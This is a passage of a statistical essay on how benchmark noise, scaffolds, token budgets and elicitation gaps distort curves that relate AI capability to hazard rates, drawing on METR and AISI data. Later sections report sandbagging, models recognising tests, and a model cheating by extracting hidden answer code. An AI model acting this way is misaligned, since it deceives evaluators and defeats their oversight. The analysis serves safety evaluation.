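| Average | 8.1 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
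| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 |

Typing errors and padding each lower the average model's score by between 8 and 9 points, but their effects on the slope would be very different. Typing errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, so nearly all of that error is shared. Padding lowers GPT-5's score by less than 1 point and the smallest Llama model's by more than 21. If an error this variable were independent of capability, it would reduce λ to 0.82 in a sample with a true standard deviation of 15 points. But padding generally lowers small models' scores the most, which widens the gaps between weak and strong models and flattens the slope further.

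These are worst cases, since the table shows the most damaging change of each kind. They also include some run-to-run noise, because the researchers ran each version only once. The same caveat applies to their finding that rewording can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. That figure is a share of the variance in one model's right and wrong answers, so, like the intraclass correlation, it isn't an estimate of 1 − λ.

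The pattern is different among frontier models. Padding affects Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 about equally, but paraphrasing lowers GPT-5's score by 5.3 points more than Claude Opus 4.5's. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, and two models are too few to estimate the typical error. Still, a modeller who compared these two on one wording could easily mistake a difference in prompt sensitivity for a difference in capability.

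In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report effects that look far larger. They gave eight open-weight models an average of 20 rewordings of each problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

These extremes are a poor guide to the noise in a score. If a benchmark used one randomly chosen wording for each problem, the lucky and unlucky choices would mostly cancel out over 500 problems. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that already solves 93% of the problems has little left to gain. Their more useful finding for a modeller is that largely the same kinds of rewording did the most damage across models,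 which again points to a large shared error.

The clearest evidence of model-specific error comes from an experiment that held knowledge constant. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each set in its own language. These multiple-choice tests count the answer whose exact wording the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice. The smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When the two models wrote out their own answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

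The gap came largely from how closely the wording of the answers matched each model's training text. Scoring each answer by its most probable paraphrase reduced the gaps on the multiple-choice benchmarks to below 1 point. Across the benchmarks, ordinary scoring had produced false gaps of more than 2 points. A false gap of 2 points between two equally capable models corresponds to an error of about 1.4 points in each score, and repeated runs would not reveal it, because the wording favours the same model every time. Janeiro and colleagues found similar sensitivity in open-weight models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. The problem is specific to tests that compare the answer with a fixed wording, so it should be much smaller on a coding benchmark that checks whether the program works.

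### Graders and infrastructure

The same experiment gives an idea of how much the scoring method matters. Janeiro and colleagues scored the two models' answers by four common rules. Depending on the rule, the English model scored from 61.2% to 71.6% and the Spanish model from 56.9% to 66.3%. The two models' scores mostly moved together, since both did best and worst under the same rules, but the gap between them still varied from 4.4 to 8.0 points.

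Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the rewordings and mark the answers. When they replaced both the checker and the marker, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in another fell from 45.9% to 36.2%. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99. So a stricter or more lenient grader seems to shift all models in much the same way. A grader that favours one model's style would distort the slope more, as would one that misses cheating, because some models cheat more than others. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores.

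Infrastructure error is the hardest to quantify. Mustahsan and colleagues gave each question a limit of 120 seconds and counted any failure to respond as a wrong answer, so the score would have dropped on a day when a search service was slow. They note that most benchmarks do not measure this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs include some of it but cannot separate it from the models' own randomness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation should take about a day of computing but usually takes one or two weeks, partly because the system breaks or the tasks need repairs. If evaluators overlook a fault with one company's servers, the error affects only that company's models, and repeating the test during the same week won't remove it.

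### METR's time horizon

METR publishes time horizons with confidence intervals. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing, whereas AISI uses 80%. METR runs each model six times on each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

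The interval's upper end is 11.2 times its lower end, so it is 3.5 doublings wide on the log scale that suits time horizons. A 95% interval for a normally distributed error is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.89 doublings. METR's intervals for earlier models were narrower, typically extending by a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.51 doublings.

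The effect on λ again depends on the sample. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The table assumes that the models' true horizons are evenly spread on the log scale between two of these values.

| Range of models | Doublings between weakest and strongest | λ with a standard error of 0.89 | λ with a standard error of 0.51 |
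|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

With a λ of 0.38, a slope fitted to recent frontier models would be little more than a third of the true one. But this calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the whole interval as model-specific error. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the set of tasks many times and re-estimating the horizon each time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wide mainly because other sets of tasks could have been harder or easier. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for instance, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so its result depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

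However, all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If three-quarters of the error variance were shared across models, the λ of 0.38 would rise to 0.71 and the λ of 0.86 to 0.96. The true proportion could be higher or lower.

In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than one standard error for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because the error moved all the models' horizons together.

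A comparison with a second measure of capability also suggests that λ is higher than the intervals imply. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted METR's horizons from an index of general capability, with an R² of 0.977 for 14 models. If the two measures have independent errors, R² is the product of their reliability ratios, so neither λ could be much below 0.98. This is probably too optimistic, because Donahue got this fit after narrowing the sample from 19 models to recent reasoning models. The errors also may not be independent, since a developer who trains a model heavily on coding could inflate both measures.

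Errors stop being shared when a model nears the limit of the test. METR's set contained few long tasks, so the strongest models' results depended on a handful of them. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example from late 2026. It estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. The analysts then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assuming the model would fail them all. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour, so the choice of tasks alone moved it by three doublings. Adding such tasks would hardly affect the estimate for a weak model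 that already fails most hour-long tasks, so this error would not cancel when comparing the two models.

Combining scores from different versions of a test has a similar effect. METR changed its set of tasks between versions 1.0 and 1.1 and corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. If a modeller mixes scores from the old and new versions, an error shared by every score from one version becomes a difference between groups of models.

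The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

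For a model in the flat range, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot, so horizons are noisier there. Horizons also exaggerate the differences in capability between models in that range, so a curve of risk against log horizon would look too flat there even if METR had measured every horizon without error.

METR's latest estimates come from a new set with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR now estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

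Faster progress partly offsets the greater noise, because it spreads the models further apart. With a doubling time of six or seven months, frontier models released over one year would span fewer than two doublings, and a model-specific standard error of 0.89 would give a λ of about 0.26. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would span 3.3 doublings, and the same standard error would give a λ of about 0.54.

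### Wide samples and frontier samples

The next table converts several of the model-specific errors into values of λ for benchmarks scored in percentage points. True scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the wide sample and 3 points in the frontier sample.

| Source of error | Standard deviation of the error (points) | λ, wide sample | λ, frontier sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
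| One run of HumanEval (164 tasks), including the choice of questions | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| One run of GAIA's hardest level (26 tasks) | 5.9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Typing errors and odd spacing | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Wording of multiple-choice answers | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

When a sample of models spans a wide range of capability, random noise in a single run of a benchmark with a few hundred questions flattens the slope by only a few per cent. Noise flattens it more when the test is very small or the format confuses weak models, as the padded prompts do. A modeller who finds a surprisingly shallow slope across a wide sample should therefore consider other explanations before random noise.

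Among frontier models, run-to-run variance matters most on coding and other agentic tests, and it matters more when the benchmark has fewer tasks. On multiple-choice tests, a wording that happens to suit one model can add as much error. If both errors were present, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.4 points, λ would be 0.68 in the frontier sample, close to the running example's 0.7, but still 0.98 in the wide sample.

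## Incomplete elicitation and other errors that are not random

A capability score can also be wrong because of an elicitation shortfall, the gap between what a model could do with good prompting, tools and computation and what it did in the evaluation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to narrow this gap, such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of it criticise each other's work. According to AISI, these techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

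Repeating a test does not reveal the shortfall, because every repetition uses the same prompt, tools and budget. A shortfall that is equal for all models does not change the fitted slope, and one that varies randomly between models flattens it. A shortfall that grows with capability, or that is related to the hazard, violates one of the two independence conditions for classical error. The fitted slope can then be too steep or have the wrong sign.

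### Equal shortfalls

Suppose that every model scores d points below its true capability, so that W = X − d. Then

α + βX = (α + βd) + βW.

The slope is still β and only the intercept changes, as with the error that all models share when they answer the same questions. In the earlier twelve-model example, the odds of an unauthorised action doubled every 15 points, and the hazard rate at a score of 50 was about 4%. Suppose all twelve scores were 15 points too low. If a developer then fully elicited a new model and entered its score of 65, the curve would predict unauthorised actions in nearly 8% of runs, but the true rate would be about 4%.

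Whether shortfalls are equal across models depends on the scale. A limit that cuts every model's time horizon to a quarter lowers each horizon by two doublings, which is a constant on the log scale. In hours, the shortfall is 3 for a model with a 4-hour horizon and 12 for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

On some benchmarks, limited computation lowers scores very little for any model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task and summarised their earlier work when they ran short of context. Compared with the budgets typical of published results, these larger budgets raised scores by an average of only 0.3 points on both HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and SWE-Bench Pro, a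 set of software problems.

The same change added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. These gains varied between models by about as much as their average, so a modeller who used typical scores from either benchmark could not assume that the shortfall was the same for every model.

### Shortfalls that vary at random

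If the shortfall varies between models for reasons unrelated to capability or hazard, it acts like any other random error. Its average shifts the line sideways, and its variance adds to var(U).

The choice of scaffold can cause this kind of variation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three scaffolds: a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, one that plans everything before acting, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. Leaving out attempts affected by a software fault raised the gap for Opus to 28 points.

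If an evaluator chose the worst scaffold for each model, the shortfalls relative to the best scaffold would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points (using the gaps before the exclusion). This would reduce λ to 0.23 in the earlier frontier sample, where true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and to 0.88 in the wide sample, where they had a standard deviation of 15 points.

These values are close to a worst case. The best of three noisy results is partly lucky, which inflates the gaps, and the simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a larger comparison by Ndzomga (2026), which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the ranking of the models stayed stable, which suggests that much of the shortfall was common to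 all the models.

Errors are also not random if evaluators put more effort into some kinds of model than others. In its original study of time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. If evaluators work hardest on the strongest models, the weaker models' scores fall furthest below their true capability, and the measured gap between weak and strong is too wide. This could matter a good deal when the models being compared are similar. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on some agentic tasks, better elicitation changed performance much more than moving from one version of a model to the next.

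### Shortfalls that grow with capability

Limits on computation tend to have the opposite effect, because they lower the scores of strong models the most. AISI compared the tokens that models needed for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the time that skilled people needed. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can hide much of what a strong model can do but doesn't change the score of a model that would have failed those tasks anyway. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

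Evidence from March 2026 suggests that incomplete elicitation affects newer models more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Until late 2025, extra computation rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

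In July 2026, AISI estimated that, among models released over the previous year, the frontier trend in time horizons on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents ...*, horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

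So the low-budget scores compress the differences between models, much as a benchmark's ceiling does. If b is the share of each true difference that survives in the score, then

W = a + bX + U.

Putting this into the formula for the fitted slope gives

fitted slope = bβ var(X) / (b² var(X) + var(U)).

Let λ′ be the reliability of the compressed score, the share of its variance that reflects true differences in capability:

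λ′ = b² var(X) / (b² var(X) + var(U)).

The fitted slope is then

(β / b) × λ′.

Noise multiplies the slope by λ′, which flattens it, and compression multiplies it by 1/b, which steepens it. The fitted slope is therefore too shallow only if λ′ is smaller than b.

If we treat the 50-million-token score as true capability, a 60% steeper trend implies b = 1/1.6, or 0.625. With a λ′ of 0.7, the fitted slope would be 1.12 times the true one, so a modeller who considered only noise would get the direction of the bias wrong.

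A simple example shows why compression has this effect. Suppose that frontier horizons double every 80 days at the low budget and every 50 days at the high budget, and that the hazard rate rises 16-fold over 400 days. At the low budget, this increase spans five doublings, so the hazard appears to grow by 74% per doubling. At the high budget, it spans eight doublings, which gives 41% per doubling. A modeller who applied the 74% figure to horizons measured at the high budget would greatly overstate the risk from the next generation of models.

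Economists have studied the same problem in earnings data. Haider and Solon (2006), in *Life-Cycle Variation in the Association between Current and Lifetime Earnings*, point out that the earnings of people with high lifetime earnings tend to grow quickly. Comparing people early in their careers therefore understates the eventual gap between high and low earners, much as a small token budget understates the gap between strong and weak models. Their formula for the bias matches the one above. They note that when b is below 1 and there is little noise, using one year's earnings in place of lifetime earnings exaggerates the slope.

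### How strong the compression is

The estimate of 0.625 for b is uncertain, and the individual horizons that AISI reports suggest milder compression. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the low budget to about 4 hours at the high one, while the frontier horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours. The frontier was therefore ahead of that model by a factor of 3 (1.58 doublings) at the low budget and 3.5 (1.81 doublings) at the high one, which gives a b of about 0.88. Most of the shortfall on the log scale was shared, since the low budget shortened both horizons by more than two and a half doublings.

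The table shows the fitted slope as a multiple of the true slope for three values of b. The values of λ′ are the ones calculated earlier for METR's time horizons, assuming either that all of the error is specific to each model or that three-quarters of it is shared.

| Sample | λ′ | No compression (b = 1) | Mild compression (b = 0.88) | Strong compression (b = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, no shared error | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
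| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, mostly shared error | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, no shared error | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, mostly shared error | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.54 |

METR's tasks and budgets differ from AISI's, so the table only illustrates the range of possibilities. In wide samples there is so little noise that even mild compression roughly cancels the attenuation. Among recent frontier models, the direction of the bias depends on how much of the error is shared.

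The 60% figure compares two trends over time, so it gives b accurately only if the log of low-budget horizons rises linearly with the log of high-budget ones. Noise in the horizons should not flatten either trend, because the horizontal axis is release date, which is known exactly. But the horizons near the frontier are partly extrapolated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, which is shorter than the frontier horizon of 14 hours. With the 2.5-million-token limit, one model, Claude Mythos Preview, already completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

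A larger uncertainty is whether 50 million tokens is enough. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at that limit. They describe their results as a lower bound because they used only simple elicitation methods. If the newest models would gain the most from a larger budget, compression is stronger than the 60% figure implies.

The right budget for elicitation depends on the hazard. METR (2026) treats an AI agent's performance as a curve of score against the money, time or tokens spent. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost only around $10 on average, which few attackers would find prohibitive. If a product gives the model only 2.5 million tokens, scores measured at that limit have no compression to correct.

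Compression estimated on one benchmark may not apply to another. McFadyen and colleagues found that exceeding the largest budget in common use added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. These findings are compatible because published tests on these benchmarks often allow several million tokens. Compression from computation should therefore be small on coding evaluations with large token budgets and larger on those with tight ones.

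The value of b may also vary along a single scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat range in METR's time horizons, so a value of b estimated from models with horizons of several hours may not hold for older models with horizons of several minutes.

Some forms of elicitation help weaker models more than stronger ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but newer models tended to gain less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

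If the standard of full elicitation includes many independent attempts, a score from a single attempt understates the older models most. The measured gaps are then too wide, and b is above 1. The same happens when badly formatted prompts confuse small models. Widening the gaps flattens the slope more than noise alone does. With a b of 1.25 and a λ′ of 0.9, the fitted slope would be 0.72 times the true one.

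The usual correction for noise makes the bias from compression worse. If b were 0.625 and a modeller ran every test twice at the low budget, the agreement between the two sets of scores would give a λ′ of 0.7. Dividing the fitted slope by 0.7 would take it from 12% too steep to 60% too steep.

Nutrition researchers have a similar difficulty with food diaries, whose errors depend on how much people really eat. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) shows that repeating the same measurement can't reveal b. It suggests rerunning the analysis with a range of plausible values of b. An evaluator could narrow that range for AI models by running some of them at a much larger budget.

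### Errors related to the hazard

Differential error is error in the capability score that is related to the hazard outcome even at a fixed true capability. In the earlier derivation, premise 3 made cov(ε, U) zero, where ε is the part of the hazard that capability does not explain. Without that premise, the fitted slope is

λβ + cov(ε, U) / var(W).

If models that score unusually low for their capability are also unusually hazardous, cov(ε, U) is negative and the slope falls further than it would from noise alone. The slope changes sign if cov(ε, U) is below −β var(X).

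Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, could have this effect. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may do badly on purpose if it recognises a test of dangerous capabilities, since a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can already distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

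In the running example, the true slope is 1 and ordinary noise gives a λ of 0.7. Suppose one model in ten also underperforms by two standard deviations and has a hazard rate e² (about 7.4) times what its capability would suggest. The covariance between these extra errors and the log hazard rate is then −2 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or −0.36, and the errors raise the variance of the scores from 1.43 to 1.79. The fitted slope is (1 − 0.36) / 1.79, or 0.36, about half the 0.7 that ordinary noise alone would give.

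In a sample with half the spread of true capability, the same behaviour would give a slope of −0.11, so hazard would seem to fall as capability rises even though the true slope is unchanged. If stronger models were more likely to underperform on purpose, that would also compress the scores, and the net result would depend on which effect was larger.

Cheating on tests can bias the slope in either direction, depending on how evaluators score it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table shows how METR's time horizon estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

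| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, about five times the standard error of 0.89 doublings calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5. More runs would not remove the difference. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

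Cheating is also an unauthorised action, and a model that cheats on a software test may well ignore instructions elsewhere. If evaluators count cheating as failure, they underrate such models, some of which could have solved the tasks honestly, and this flattens the estimated slope. If evaluators count cheating as success, the most hazardous models get scores that are too high, which steepens the slope. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which prevents inflated scores, but the error still depends on the hazard.

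A shared test setup can also steepen the estimated slope. Suppose the same scaffold runs both the capability test and the misbehaviour test. A model that the scaffold suits will score well and get further with any harmful action it attempts, while a model whose runs often crash will score badly and have few opportunities to misbehave. Errors in the capability score are then positively correlated with the measured hazard.

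Epidemiologists face this problem when people report their exposure and their illness in the same questionnaire. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists such surveys among the exceptions to the rule that measurement error weakens an association. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes the general pattern, in which errors in different variables are related because they share a cause.

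In the running example, suppose all the noise in the scores comes from how well the scaffold suits each model. If a better-suited scaffold raises log hazard as much as an equal gain in true capability would, cov(ε, U) exactly cancels the attenuation, and the fitted slope is 1. If the scaffold has twice that effect on log hazard, the slope is 1.3.

It is unclear how often scaffolds affect hazards this strongly. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study by Gringras (2026) of six frontier models and 62,808 evaluations, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety once the test format was held constant. A modeller can avoid much of the problem by using different scaffolds for the two tests.

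That would not help if a model recognised both as tests. It might then hide its abilities in one and behave well in the other, which would give it a low capability score and a low measured hazard. This would make the fitted slope steeper, but the curve could still badly understate the model's hazard in real use.

### Adding release date or developer

Modellers may try to remove such errors by adding release date and developer to the regression, but by the earlier formula for λ₁, random noise then attenuates the estimated effect of capability on risk even more.

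How much more harmful the measurement error becomes depends on how well the added predictors explain capability, and release date explains a lot of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that general capability is strongly correlated with release date and training compute. It also reports that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

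The confidence intervals for four early reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini to o3, imply a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all of that error were specific to each model, λ would be about 0.92 for models spread evenly over one year's progress. So a λ of 0.90 is a reasonable starting point for a good general index.

With the variance of true capability set to 1, a λ of 0.90 means an error variance of 0.11. If release date and developer explain 80% of true capability, they leave a variance of 0.2 unexplained. The reliability ratio is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.11), or about 0.64. Adding these predictors makes the slope 36% too shallow instead of 10%, although the scores are as accurate as before.

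As in the earlier example with release date alone, the coefficients on the added predictors absorb the rest of capability's effect. Suppose two developers' models are equally hazardous at equal capability, but among models released at the same time, the first developer's are on average one standard deviation more capable. In the running example, with a true slope of 1, the regression would attribute 0.36 of the difference in log hazard to the developer, so the first developer's models would seem 43% more hazardous than their capability could explain.

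Psychologists run the same risk when they try to show that a new trait predicts behaviour beyond what an old one predicts. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positive rates could approach 100% when samples were large and measures only moderately reliable. Their work also suggested that the problem might be worst at intermediate levels of reliability, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* later concluded that this pattern is an artefact. In the AI example, where release date is known exactly, a noisier capability score always makes the false effect of date larger.

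Comparisons of AI models usually include too few models for this false effect to be statistically significant. If release date alone explained the 80%, each standard deviation of date would appear to raise log hazard by 0.32. If other influences on log hazard have a variance of 1, an analyst would need about 300 models to have an 80% chance of mistaking this for a real effect. With a dozen models, the false effect would seldom be significant unless the analyst wrongly treated every test run as a separate observation.

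Adding predictors can still be worthwhile when the errors depend on the developer. In May 2026, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general ECI scores. If a modeller used a software benchmark to represent general capability, Claude models would tend to score too high. If they also had unusually low or high hazard rates for their capability, the error would be differential. Including the developer as a predictor removes the average error for each company's models but lowers λ.

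Scaffolds may cause the same type of error. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater outperformed the simple loop on harder tasks for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The advantage depended more on model family than on capability. Contrary to the study's prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured scaffolds on harder tasks than any other Claude model did.

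Release date can correct for limited computation in a similar way, but only if the shortfall depends on when a model came out rather than on its capability. Newer frontier models are also more capable, so the data can hardly distinguish the two. If the shortfall depends on capability, the compression remains, and Haider and Solon's formula applies with the leftover variance in place of the full variance. With a b of 0.625 and a λ′ of 0.90, the fitted slope is 1.44 times the true slope before release date and developer are added to the regression and 1.03 times afterwards. The second estimate is nearly right only because the extra attenuation happens to offset the compression.

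## When a flattened slope misleads and when it does not

The argument that modellers understate risk applies only when they want to know how steeply risk rises with true capability, and often they don't. A developer may only want to predict how often its next model will cause harm, given that model's score on the usual benchmark. If the new model comes from the same population as the earlier ones and is scored on the same noisy test, the flattened curve already gives the best prediction, and correcting the slope makes it worse.

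### Predicting from a noisy score

In the running example, each standard deviation of true capability multiplies the hazard rate by 2.7, and λ is 0.7. If a new model scores 3, its true capability is probably lower, because a score that high usually includes some luck. Models with this score have an average true capability of 2.1, and the flattened curve correctly predicts their average hazard rate of 0.0095. A modeller who corrected the slope to 1 but still entered the score of 3 would predict 0.020, which is too high by a factor of 2.1.

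Over the whole population, the flattened curve predicts the right number of harmful events and the corrected curve predicts 24% too many. The corrected curve works for a noisy score of 3 only if the analyst first shrinks the score to 2.1 and then averages over the remaining uncertainty about the AI model's capability, which again gives 0.0095.

*MEBoost* (2017) describes a similar argument by the statistician Buonaccorsi against correcting for measurement error when future predictions will also use noisy measurements. In simple linear regression with a large sample, a model that ignores the error predicts at least as well as one that corrects for it. But in *MEBoost*'s simulations, correction improved predictions even when they were made from noisy measurements. The method selects among many predictors, so correction may have helped by selecting better ones, which isn't possible for a curve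 with a single capability score.

### A new model measured more carefully

The objection fails if the new score's reliability differs from that of the old scores. The best slope to apply to a new score is β times that score's reliability ratio, but the fitted slope reflects the old scores' ratio.

Suppose each earlier model was tested once, but the developer runs the new model four times and averages the results. If all the noise varies between runs, λ for the new score is 0.90. A new model with an average score of 3 has an expected hazard rate of about 0.016, but the flattened curve still predicts 0.0095. This difference in testing is plausible, because most published scores come from a single run and a developer has good reason to test its own new model more thoroughly.

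Medical researchers face the same problem. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) notes that cost may force a study to use error-prone measurements even though later treatment decisions will use accurate ones. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated the consequences in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They fitted logistic models to 2,000 simulated patients and tested them on new groups of 2,000 whose predictors were measured with more, less or the same amount of noise.

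One measure of the predictions was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and above 1 when they are too close to the average. The slope was 1.0 when both groups had equal noise. Its median was 3.1 when the new group had less noise and 0.38 when it had more. These medians are extreme because the noise was sometimes twice as variable as the predictor.

More precise measurements still improved the ranking of patients. A patient who had the event now had a 0.75 chance, up from 0.66, of receiving a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. An AI developer who checked only whether a risk curve ranked new models correctly could therefore miss that its predicted rates were far too low for the most dangerous models.

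### Models above the range of the data

A flattened curve can also mislead when the new model takes the same test. In the running example, fewer than one model in 150 would score 3 or more, so a new release that does may well belong to a stronger generation. If that generation has an average true capability of 3 and the same spread as before, a score of 3 is as likely to understate the model's true capability as to overstate it. The expected hazard rate is then 0.023, about 2.5 times what the flattened curve predicts. Developers generally intend new frontier models to surpass their predecessors, so the assumption of an unchanged population is weakest for these models, which also carry the highest stakes.

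If a model's true capability is known to be 3, the flattened curve gives a hazard rate of 0.0095 instead of the true 0.020, which is too low by a factor of 2.1. At a true capability of −2, the curve's rate is too high by the same factor. The table shows how these errors depend on λ.

| λ | True ÷ predicted hazard at −2 | At 3 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
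| 0.70 | 0.47 | 2.12 | 3.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.49 | 9.49 |

The overstatement for weak models matters when a developer judges a release by its marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations increasingly do this. If the baseline model is at −2 and the new one is at 3, the true hazard rates differ by a factor of 148, but the flattened curve with a λ of 0.7 gives a factor of 33.

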